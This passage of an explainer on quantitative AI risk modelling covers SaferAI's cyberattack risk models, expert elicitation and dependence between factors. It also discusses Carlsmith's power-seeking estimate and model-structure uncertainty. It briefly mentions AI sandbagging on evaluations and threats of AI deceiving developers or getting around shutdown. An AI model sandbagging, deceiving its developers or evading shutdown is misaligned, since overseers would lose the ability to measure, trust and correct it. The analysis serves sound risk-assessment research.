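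In its notes on this estimate, the team warns that the source material is weak. To test whether expert review would catch mistakes, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three, and suggested 60% for the chance of running code, which the team had changed from 50% to 85%. But the changes were large (one went from 90% to 25%), so the test is only weak evidence that a reviewer would catch smaller errors.

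### One expert per draw

Taking all the factors in a run from one expert keeps a pessimist's answers together. Suppose two experts each estimate two factors:

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Pessimist | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

If the program takes both factors from the same expert in each run, half of the runs give 1 successful attack a year and half give 50, with a mean of 25.5. If it picks an expert separately for each factor, it gives 1, 5, 10 and 50 equally often, with a mean of 16.5. The 5 and the 10 come from pairing one expert's view of the attempts with the other's view of success, combinations that neither expert believes.

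The difference grows with the number of factors. Suppose that in the network attack, an optimistic expert puts all five factors at the bottom of their ranges and a pessimistic expert puts them all at the top. The mean loss is $62.5 million if the program keeps each expert's answers together and $8.2 million if it mixes them.

Another reason to keep them together is Murray and colleagues' warning that experts who estimate narrow steps may each have a different mechanism in mind, so a mixture of their answers may not describe any coherent attack.

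However, picking one expert per run captures only the disagreement between experts. The program still draws the factors independently within each expert's answers. If both experts had given the full log-uniform ranges for the network attack, this rule would change nothing, and the result would still miss any unknown that affects several factors at once.

### AI capability as a common cause

The most obvious shared unknown is how capable the AI is. SaferAI's method partly accounts for this, because every estimate of AI's effect depends on a benchmark score. A higher score can raise the number of attackers, their success rates and the damage together, so the score acts as a common parent of all three.

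Experts also have to judge what the score means outside the test, since an AI that solves hacking puzzles may or may not be very useful in real attacks. If it is more useful than an expert expected, that expert's estimates for most of the steps will probably be too low. The expert can widen each range to allow for this, but the program then treats the uncertainty in each step as independent of the others.

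The score itself may also be too low. Evaluators may not try hard enough to bring out an AI's abilities, or the AI may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues describe such under-elicitation as a massive common cause of underestimation across all risk models. They expect the estimated probability of under-elicitation would influence the results more than any other parameter.

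A rough calculation supports this. If a risk model multiplies ten factors and the AI's hidden abilities raise each by 20%, the risk is about six times the model's estimate. Even a one-in-five chance that evaluators have missed such abilities doubles the mean risk. Adding more scenarios doesn't average this error out, because they all rely on the same evaluations.

The network SaferAI uses to model cyberattack risk can accept a distribution of benchmark scores instead of a single score, so an analyst could include uncertainty about the scores. The main published results use fixed scores.

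### What the method leaves out

Murray and colleagues explain most of the method's omissions as simplifications for a first version. The program uses a single Monte Carlo loop, whose randomness represents only epistemic uncertainty about the factors. It has no inner loop to simulate good and bad years. Suppose everyone knew that a certain attack succeeds once every ten years on average and costs $1 billion. The method would give an expected annual damage of $100 million, with no spread. In reality, about nine years in ten would have no damage, and the rest would have $1 billion or more.

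The output therefore shows only how likely the *expected* annual damage is to exceed some amount. It can't give the probability that next year's actual damage will exceed that amount, although the paper's abstract offers a claim of that kind as an example. The difference is small for ransomware that hits thousands of small companies a year, and large for rare attacks on power grids.

Fat tails cause a related problem. The experts estimate average damage, and it is hard to factor rare disasters into an average by intuition. If one attack in 1,000 costs $5 billion and the rest cost $1 million each, the mean is about $6 million, but an expert who forgets the rare case will estimate $1 million. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates risk when damage has a fat tail, and they recommend modelling the tail separately.

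The model also has no leak term, an allowance for ways attackers could succeed that the model leaves out. If the listed steps give a 1% chance of success and attackers have a 2% chance of succeeding in some other way, the true chance is about 3%.

More people would presumably attempt an attack that usually works, but the model doesn't link the number of actors to the probability of success. If the optimist and pessimist above represent two equally likely states of the world, ignoring this link lowers the mean number of successful attacks from 25.5 to 16.5. A copula or an extra common parent could represent the link, but the team left both out of its cyber models for simplicity.

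The team also considered imprecise probability, including Dempster–Shafer theory, but decided against it partly because the calculations can be demanding. That is a weak reason here, because the estimated damage rises when any factor rises. Two runs per expert, one with every factor at its low end and one with every factor at its high end, are therefore enough to get a range. For the ransomware attack on small companies, the baseline ranges for three of the steps are 20% to 90%, 25% to 90% and 75% to 95%. Multiplying the low ends and then the high ends puts the chance of completing all three steps between 4% and 77%. The experts already give a range and their confidence in it, which is what evidence theory needs, so the team could report such bounds beside the simulation without asking the experts any new questions.

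### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It uses two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

The team compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best available in October 2025, when the leading systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was an AI that reliably solves the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. The October 2025 level raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, and the higher level raised it further. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

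Human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Nine of the 43 invited experts took part. Each had to supply about 50 sets of estimates, because the scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the estimates by simulating five security professionals with different backgrounds.

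In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The resulting estimates of how much AI increases total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten, because the model multiplies its inputs and their errors multiply too. If the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage were all 70% too low, the result would be too low by a factor of 37.

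The human estimates are also problematic because their distribution of total risk is so skewed that the mean lies above the 75% quantile. A few extreme answers can cause this. If eight experts think AI doubles the risk and a ninth thinks AI multiplies the risk by 50, the mean increase is more than sevenfold, while the median is twofold.

Every expert's answers have equal weight, including some that look like mistakes. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently because they ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for a factor at every level of difficulty. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some seem to have taken little account of their colleagues' disagreement. These checks don't show which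 experts were right. Cooke's performance weights would require test questions with known answers, which the method doesn't include.

The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did. The human experts' distributions developed heavier tails as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems at work, but the simulated experts' distributions showed no such pattern. Because language models are overconfident, the narrower ranges in the other eight scenarios are not evidence that those risks are better understood.

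### When AI appears to reduce the risk

In two of the nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI at the October 2025 level appeared to lower the risk. Murray and colleagues give two causes that work together. The simulated experts often argued that current AI tools would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. The experts also gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowered the mean.

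Here is how the second cause works for a PERT distribution, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. Suppose the factor is damage in millions of dollars:

| | Lower limit a | Most likely value m | Upper limit b | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 2 | 21 | 5 |
| With AI | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The simulated expert's most likely value for the damage from an attack is a quarter higher with AI than without it. But the mean is half as large because the estimate with AI has no long upper tail, even though no one has argued that AI rules out the most expensive attacks.

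Small reductions also add up across factors. If the means of four factors each fall by 10%, the estimated risk falls by 34%.

Analysts can separate the two causes by keeping the baseline's shape. In the example, multiplying the whole baseline distribution by 1.25 would raise the mean to $6.25 million, and any remaining reduction in risk would come from the experts' arguments about AI. The same distortion probably affects scenarios where the total rose. In the data breach scenario, for example, the team attributes the apparent fall in one factor to the same causes, so AI's effect there may be larger than the results suggest.

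### The Berkeley network

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a different use of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with probabilities attached to the links between them. They want to use the networks to estimate how likely it is that AI has pushed a threat past an intolerable level. Their example models phishing, with variables that include the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters, and the result is whether an employee opens a malicious email. SaferAI's cyber models don't represent defenders' responses to AI in as much detail.

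The network can start with experts' estimates and update them as data arrive. The Berkeley group suggests converting an expert's confidence into a number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert thinks employees open 20% of AI-written phishing emails, and the expert's confidence is treated as equivalent to ten observations, 2 of them opened emails. If employees then open 35 of 100 test emails, the estimate becomes 37 out of 110, or 34%. If the expert's confidence were equivalent to 200 observations, the estimate would be only 25%. An expert's overconfidence can therefore keep the estimate near a wrong value for a long time.

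Analysts can also use a network to infer the likely causes of an event and to find which change in AI capability would do most to push the risk past a threshold. SaferAI built its simplified networks to calculate the overall chance of success, so they don't support every analysis of this kind.

The Berkeley group prefers Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation, partly because, in its view, simulation typically needs established historical data. But SaferAI runs Monte Carlo simulations through a Bayesian network using experts' estimates. Both approaches need probabilities as inputs, and a more detailed network needs more of them. If a variable depends on four others with three possible states each, someone has to supply its probabilities for all 81 combinations of those states.

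If each of those probabilities is a single number, the network's output is also a single number, such as a 12% chance that the risk is intolerable. To show how uncertain that 12% is, the analyst has to put distributions or ranges on the probabilities.

### Estimates in bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) estimates risk without precise probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, the method sorts likelihood and severity into bands that span orders of magnitude, then combines them into one of ten risk levels. The likelihood of harm is the product of three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm.

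Probability bands suit weak evidence, but multiplying them produces a wider band. If each of the three probabilities is between 1% and 10%, their product is between one in a million and one in a thousand. An assessor who reports a single tenfold band has made a further judgement about where in that range the answer lies, and should explain it.

### Independence and the number of parameters

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, and researchers from both SaferAI and the Berkeley group helped write it. It concludes that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. AI abilities tend to improve together. For example, a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

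They also explain why modellers keep assuming that parameters are independent. Ten parameters already form 45 pairs, so there are soon more correlations than experts can judge. Poor estimates could add more uncertainty than they remove. The workshop paper treats this as a strong practical argument for models with few parameters.

Modellers can specify fewer numbers, though, by giving the parameters a common parent, which needs one link per parameter instead of one correlation per pair. For ten parameters, that means ten links instead of 45 correlations. An analyst can simplify further by giving every link the same strength and trying several values, as with the attackers' skill in the network attack. This shows whether the correlation would change a decision, even if the analyst doesn't know its true value.

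The workshop also raised the concern that many current methods may, in effect, give only lower bounds on total risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Such estimates can still help compare safeguards, but they can't show that a system is safe. They are true lower bounds only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high.

### Biology, manipulation and loss of control

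SaferAI has tested its method in depth only on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues believe it also applies to biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, but each raises different problems.

The lack of recent biological weapons attacks at least puts an upper limit on their baseline rate. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate, 20 years without one would give a 95% upper limit of about 0.15 per year, since a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no attacks in that time. This limit is only weak evidence about the rate in a future where AI helps many more people attempt an attack.

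Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI has published a more direct estimate for bioterrorism, which Murray and colleagues describe as a conditional calculation. Righetti assumes, for example, that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and estimates how much more likely a lone terrorist is to cause an epidemic. The result doesn't include uncertainty about what AI can do, so anyone using it as a forecast has to add that uncertainty first.

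Modellers of manipulation and loss of control have less to start from. The workshop paper reports no known equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK for either, so different teams may break the same risk into different steps. Loss of control also has no baseline without AI, so an analyst has to estimate its absolute probability rather than start from a historical rate and ask experts how much AI would raise it.

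## What happens when a model multiplies many guessed factors?

SaferAI's ransomware scenario has ten factors. Multiplying that many guesses makes the result much more uncertain than any single guess and can move the mean far from the median.

### Adding up the spreads

Since logarithms turn a product into a sum, it helps to measure each factor's uncertainty in decades, or powers of ten. A factor whose 90% range runs from a tenth of its median to ten times its median is uncertain by one decade either way. If k lognormal factors are uncertain by w1, ..., wk decades, their product is uncertain by

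W = √(w1² + ... + wk²) if the factors are independent

W = w1 + ... + wk if they all move together

For ten factors of one decade each, W is √10, or about 3.2 decades, if the factors are independent, so the true product could be about 1,450 times higher or lower than its median. If the factors move together, W is 10 decades, a factor of ten billion either way. The range is much narrower for independent factors because their errors partly cancel.

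Slight dependence between the factors undoes much of that. If the logarithms of each pair of factors have a correlation of 0.2, W is √(10 + 90 × 0.2), or 5.3 decades. Each end of the range is then more than a hundred times further from the median than under independence.

The first formula also squares each factor's width, so the widest factor dominates. If one factor is uncertain by three decades and nine others by half a decade each, W is 3.35. Measuring those nine exactly would only reduce W to 3.

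### A mean that rests on the tails

A lognormal factor that is uncertain by one decade either way has a mean 2.66 times its median, by the earlier formula. These ratios multiply when the factors are independent, so the product of ten such factors has a mean about 18,000 times its median.

Half of that mean comes from the highest 1 in 200,000 results. A simulation of 10,000 runs has a 95% chance of containing none of them, so its average will usually be far too low.

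The results that contribute most to the mean also depend on factor values outside the ranges the experts gave. If we weight each result by its size, on average four of the ten factors lie above their 90% ranges. Cutting off every factor at the ends of its 90% range lowers the mean from 18,000 times the median to about 290 times. Both figures fit the experts' answers equally well.

### The ceiling on probabilities

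The true number of attacks might be ten times an expert's best guess. If the best guess for a probability is 50%, however, the true value can be at most twice the guess, though it can be a thousand times smaller. A product of probabilities can therefore fall much further below its median than it can rise above it, and it can never exceed its smallest factor.

Suppose a catastrophe requires ten steps, and the analyst gives each step's probability a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

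| | Ten independent probabilities | One unknown probability used for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mean | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 90% range | 1 in 6.6 million to 1 in 230 | 1 in 10 trillion to 60% |

The ceiling keeps the mean within about 16 times the median when the factors are independent, compared with 18,000 times for the lognormal factors. Dependence now matters more than the tails. Using the same unknown for all ten steps raises the mean more than ninetyfold, even though each step has the same distribution in both columns.

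### The Drake equation

Astronomy offers a clear example of best guesses misleading people. The Drake equation estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. Most published estimates of N are above 100, yet nobody has detected one, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the puzzle comes from multiplying best guesses.

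"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying these guesses gives one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10^−44. But if each factor has a uniform distribution over its range, the chance of an empty galaxy is 21%.

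The mean number of civilisations is 100 in both versions, but the median is only about 9 in the version with uncertainty. This is because a few very high products raise the mean, while many low ones give few or no civilisations in the galaxy.

Sandberg and colleagues then randomly picked a published estimate for each factor, multiplied the estimates, and repeated this many times. N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, with a 30% chance of being below 1. When they instead used distributions based on their own reading of the science, the mean was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and the chance of N being below 1 was 52%.

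Most of the second result comes from one factor, the rate at which life begins, to which they gave a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 decades. Even with every other factor fixed at the most optimistic published value, the chance that N is below 1 was 41%. The 30% figure doesn't depend on that distribution, so a reader who finds 50 decades excessive can use it instead.

They also calculated how the lack of any detection changes the estimate of each factor. It lowered the estimated fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on the kind of search, but reduced the median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime by at most about half. Evidence about a product mostly changes the estimate of its least certain factor. Similarly, after several years without an incident, the company in the network attack example would learn most about whichever factor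 it knew least.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known estimate about AI made by multiplying guessed probabilities. Its argument concerns AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans and understand their situation. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps in the argument having happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
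|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
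| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new probabilities for the steps. The changes to each step could have been modest, since probabilities of 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% multiply to just over 10%.

Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the 5%. Low and high estimates for the steps gave results from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which arguments came to mind. Carlsmith also tried sampling the steps from ranges in Guesstimate, which gave a range narrower than 1% to 40%, but noted that this method missed some correlations between the steps.

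AI has advanced so much since 2021 that these probabilities are now mainly of historical interest, but the dispute over how to combine them applies to any long chain of estimates.

### Did uncertainty analysis shrink the risk?

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) applied Sandberg and colleagues' resampling to a version of Carlsmith's steps. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, asking them to assume that AI with general abilities like a person's will exist. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 draws, each taking the answer for every step from a randomly chosen respondent, and concluded that the best estimate was about 1.6% and that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%.

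The argument relies on the fact that a chain of steps can't be more probable than its least probable step. If one step has a probability of 10%, the whole chain can't exceed 10%, however probable the other steps are. This limit explains why most of the draws were low.

But it doesn't lower the mean. When factors are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, however uncertain each one is. Taking account of uncertainty therefore cannot by itself turn 18.7% into 1.6%. The fall comes from changes in how the numbers are averaged:

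| How the answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| each step from a random respondent | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| all six steps from the same respondent | 17.3% | 2.3% |

To calculate a geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. Both the 18.7% and the 1.6% use this kind of average. Bates got 18.7% by averaging the estimates for each step and then multiplying the averages. The 1.6% comes from multiplying first and then averaging the products, which gives very low products much more influence.

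To see which average to use, suppose the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 0.1%. The probability of a catastrophe is then about 25%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 3%, and an insurer who set premiums on that basis would charge far too little to cover its expected claims.

The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to pool forecasters' final probabilities, where it amounts to logarithmic pooling with equal weights. Some forecasters prefer it because it has done well on real questions. However, most of the 5,000 draws are combinations of answers that no single respondent gave.

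Mixing respondents also lowers the arithmetic mean, from 17.3% to 9.6% in this survey, because it separates the answers of people who are pessimistic about every factor. SaferAI's method avoids this by taking all the factors in a run from one expert.

Sandberg and colleagues had good reason to look beyond the mean, because they wanted the chance that billions of stars all lack civilisations, which depends on the whole distribution of N. With a single planet at stake, the probability of catastrophe is the mean, but the distribution still matters for planning research. If the risk is probably tiny but might be very high, finding out which could save a great deal of money or justify much stronger precautions. Bates also makes this argument, which doesn't depend on the 1.6%.

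### The multiple-stage fallacy

Other critics think that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives too low an answer even before any averaging. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which makes 1.6% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

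One surprise doesn't refute a forecast of 1.6%. Yudkowsky's better evidence is that after Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave about 75%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that Silver probably didn't imagine how his view of Trump would change after seeing Trump succeed. Estimates for the later steps of the network attack also need to reflect what we would learn if the earlier steps succeeded.

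Forecasters may also avoid high probabilities because they have learned to fear overconfidence. As *Multiple stage fallacy* explains, a 75% chance of winning the nomination required something like 80% for one remaining stage and 90% for the other. Those estimates might have sounded reckless without a market to support them. Small errors compound, so if six steps each have a true conditional probability of 90% and a cautious forecaster gives each one 80%, the estimate for all six is 26% instead of 53%.

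The rest of the objection is that the outcome might happen even if some of the steps don't. Carlsmith accepts this, calls the 5% a lower bound, and suggests adding a percentage point or two for other power-seeking scenarios.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95% for the steps in a three-step version of the argument. These multiply to 77%, which he suspects is still too low, partly because of the fallacy. Carlsmith's numbers for the same steps are 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Both used three steps, so the gap between 5% and 77% comes from their disagreement about AI, above all about whether people could stop systems that seek power. Rohin Shah, who summarised the argument for the Alignment Newsletter, used all six steps and got 3%, later adjusted to 4%.

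How an analyst frames the chain can also bias the answer. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith's steps describe how a catastrophe could happen, when they could instead describe what humanity must achieve to become safe. If safety requires six achievements, each with a conditional probability of 80%, the chance of safety is 26%. A forecaster who accepts both that figure and a 5% risk of catastrophe has to explain what happens in the remaining 69% of cases.

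In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) considers models in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster, and argues that the relationships between the layers make disaster more likely than it first appears. Someone with no opinion about any layer might give each an even chance of failing. With four such layers, the chance that all fail is 6% if they are independent and 50% if they always fail together.

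One defence of long chains is that the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is exact, so any error must come from the probabilities or the choice of steps. Carlsmith adds that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that a forecaster who skips the steps may overlook this. Finding a bias in long chains also doesn't show that another method is better.

### Does breaking a question into parts help?

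Experiments give some support to both sides. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between two bets. They could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, or on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. Most chose the first bet, although it was less likely to win. People therefore tend to overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects this.

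In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several main branches, people should have raised the share of failures they assigned to "all other problems" about sixfold, but they only roughly doubled it. Detailed diagrams can make people forget what is missing, as critics of long chains fear.

In 1994 Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong tested multiplication with 280 people making 1,078 estimates. Breaking a question into factors improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme and very uncertain number, but often made estimates worse for other questions. The experiments used quantities with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about chains of conditional probabilities for unprecedented events such as an AI catastrophe, even though the risk of one is also uncertain.

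Respondents to Bates's survey also estimated the overall risk directly. Their average answer was 23%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the estimates for each step. Among the 14 people who described themselves as experts, the figures were 39% and 30%. The lower products are consistent with a multiple-stage fallacy, but nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth. Asking both ways takes little extra effort, and a large gap is a reason for the analyst to go back to the experts and find out why.

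### A narrow range from other people's estimates

A Monte Carlo model from June 2026 estimates a 12.8% chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%. It covers six threats, such as AI that deceives its developers or gets around shutdown. For each threat, it multiplies the probability of the threat by the probabilities that two or three safeguards fail, then adds the six products. Each input has a triangular distribution and comes from published estimates and surveys, including Carlsmith's, or from the modellers' reading of them.

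That range is surprisingly narrow given how much experts disagree. One of the model's sources reports estimates from 10% to 80% for loss of control over superintelligent systems. The model's inputs have much narrower ranges, with a safeguard's chance of failure typically between 40% and 60%. The program also draws every input independently, so the errors partly cancel within each product and again when it adds the six products.

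Recalculating the result from the published inputs shows how much independence matters:

| Treatment of the inputs | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| drawn independently, 90% range | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| all moving together, 90% range | 6% to 23% |
| ranges alone | 4% to 30% |

Full dependence and independence are both too extreme. Methods for aligning AI and limits on computing power each appear as a safeguard against three of the threats. The program draws a new value for a safeguard each time it appears, as if it could work well against one threat and badly against another for unrelated reasons. This omits the state-of-knowledge correlation that reactor analysts learned to include.

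In the model's sensitivity test, setting the starting probabilities of all six threats to their lowest values reduces the result to 8.2%, and setting them to their highest raises it to 17.9%. Both figures are well outside the published 90% range, even though the modellers considered every input possible.

The result's agreement with expert surveys reassures the modellers, but it is weak evidence that the result is right, because the inputs came partly from those surveys and from similar estimates. The range of 11.3% to 14.4% shows only how the result changes when the chosen inputs vary independently within their chosen limits. If the sources share a mistaken view of how well safeguards work, running more simulations will make the estimate more precise without correcting that mistake.

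## What if the model itself is wrong?

Every range for the network attack so far depends on L = n × p1 × p2 × p3 × d being the right formula. Suppose criminals can also bypass all three steps by bribing an employee to disable the systems, and this works in 2% of attempts. The mean loss then rises from $2.35 million to about $5.4 million. The highest possible loss rises from $125 million to more than $140 million, so even the range from interval arithmetic is too narrow.

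Model structure uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model, including its steps, its links and what it leaves out. Better sampling of the inputs can't reduce it, because every draw goes through the same formula.

### How models go wrong

In the 19th century the physicist Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which it conducts heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but its true age is about 4.5 billion years. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, trace the error to radioactive decay, which also heats the Earth but which nobody had yet discovered. Kelvin's model relating temperature to age was wrong, so more accurate temperatures would only have narrowed a range that was too low by a factor of more than a hundred.

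Other models leave out a pathway. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb yielded 15, and its fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the physics but ignored the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that supplied most of the energy.

Missing pathways are a particular problem for AI. Reactor engineers can list most of the ways a plant might fail, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the same isn't true of AI systems, which work in open-ended settings and can produce errors that are hard to spot. SaferAI's cyber models, for instance, include no allowance for unlisted routes to a successful attack.

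Attackers also adapt, unlike pumps and valves. Suppose attackers can choose between a route that works 3% of the time and one that works 2% of the time, and they use the better one. If a safeguard cuts that route's success rate to 1.5%, a model that assumes attackers keep using it predicts half the loss. But the attackers will switch to the other route, so the loss falls by only a third. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and can't represent AI abilities that change quickly.

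Finally, the arithmetic may be wrong. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program gave figures in imperial units to another that used metric units. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies in which about 1–2% of drug doses were wrong, although a mistake could kill a patient. They think risk analysts are probably more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude. They suggest a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

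### When the computed risk is one in a billion

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, which is one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the overall probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the cause would almost certainly be something the argument got wrong.

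The result depends heavily on P(X|not A), which is the hardest part to estimate:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A flaw in an argument doesn't make its conclusion false. If someone gives a bad proof that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, dropping it is still harmless. Ord and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out that nobody knows of a way a pencil could destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Correcting for a possible flaw in the argument matters when there is a plausible mechanism for harm and the argument is the main reason to dismiss the risk.

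Retraction rates give some evidence about P(not A). Journals in one large medical database retracted about six papers in 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed arguments is probably higher.

Doubt about the argument can lower or raise a risk estimate, but it is much more likely to raise one as small as one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher. A computed risk of 10% would hardly change. In the network attack example, the simulation with independent log-uniform factors gave a 1 in 17,000 chance that L exceeds $62.5 million. If the formula has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a loss that large has a 2% chance when it is wrong, the overall chance is about 1 in 950.

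Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter. One analysis put the chance at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument.

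The case for safety had a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be here to notice if they hadn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the collider still appeared safe.

A second argument helps if it would hold even when the first fails. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments that black holes would not be a danger. Any that formed should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, those made by natural collisions would have destroyed planets and stars long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers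 still observe. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Arguments that rest on the same physics are not fully independent, though, so the gain is smaller.

### Several teams, one hazard

Giving the same problem to several teams can show how much the choice of model matters. In an exercise that Igor Linkov and Dmitriy Burmistrov reviewed in 2003, a working group of the International Atomic Energy Agency asked modellers to predict how radioactive contamination would pass into fruit. When the description of a scenario was unclear, the first predictions differed by a factor of up to ten million.

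The results differed mainly because the modellers had interpreted and simplified the problem in different ways. After several meetings about specific assumptions, the differences fell to between one and three orders of magnitude, depending on the scenario. A Monte Carlo simulation of one team's parameters would have captured only part of the original spread. The meetings removed misunderstandings, but teams can also converge because they copy one another's assumptions, so the narrower spread isn't by itself evidence of accuracy.

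In the European ASSURANCE project, which finished in the early 2000s, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. They differed widely on how often the same accidents would happen and how severe they would be. The teams that used probabilities still ranked the accidents in much the same order, which suggests that risk models may be more reliable for deciding which hazard to fix first than for deciding whether a plant is safe enough.

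### Averaging, enveloping and correcting

Analysts with several models can average them. If model i has weight wi and the weights add up to 1,

P(X) = w1 P(X|M1) + ... + wk P(X|Mk)

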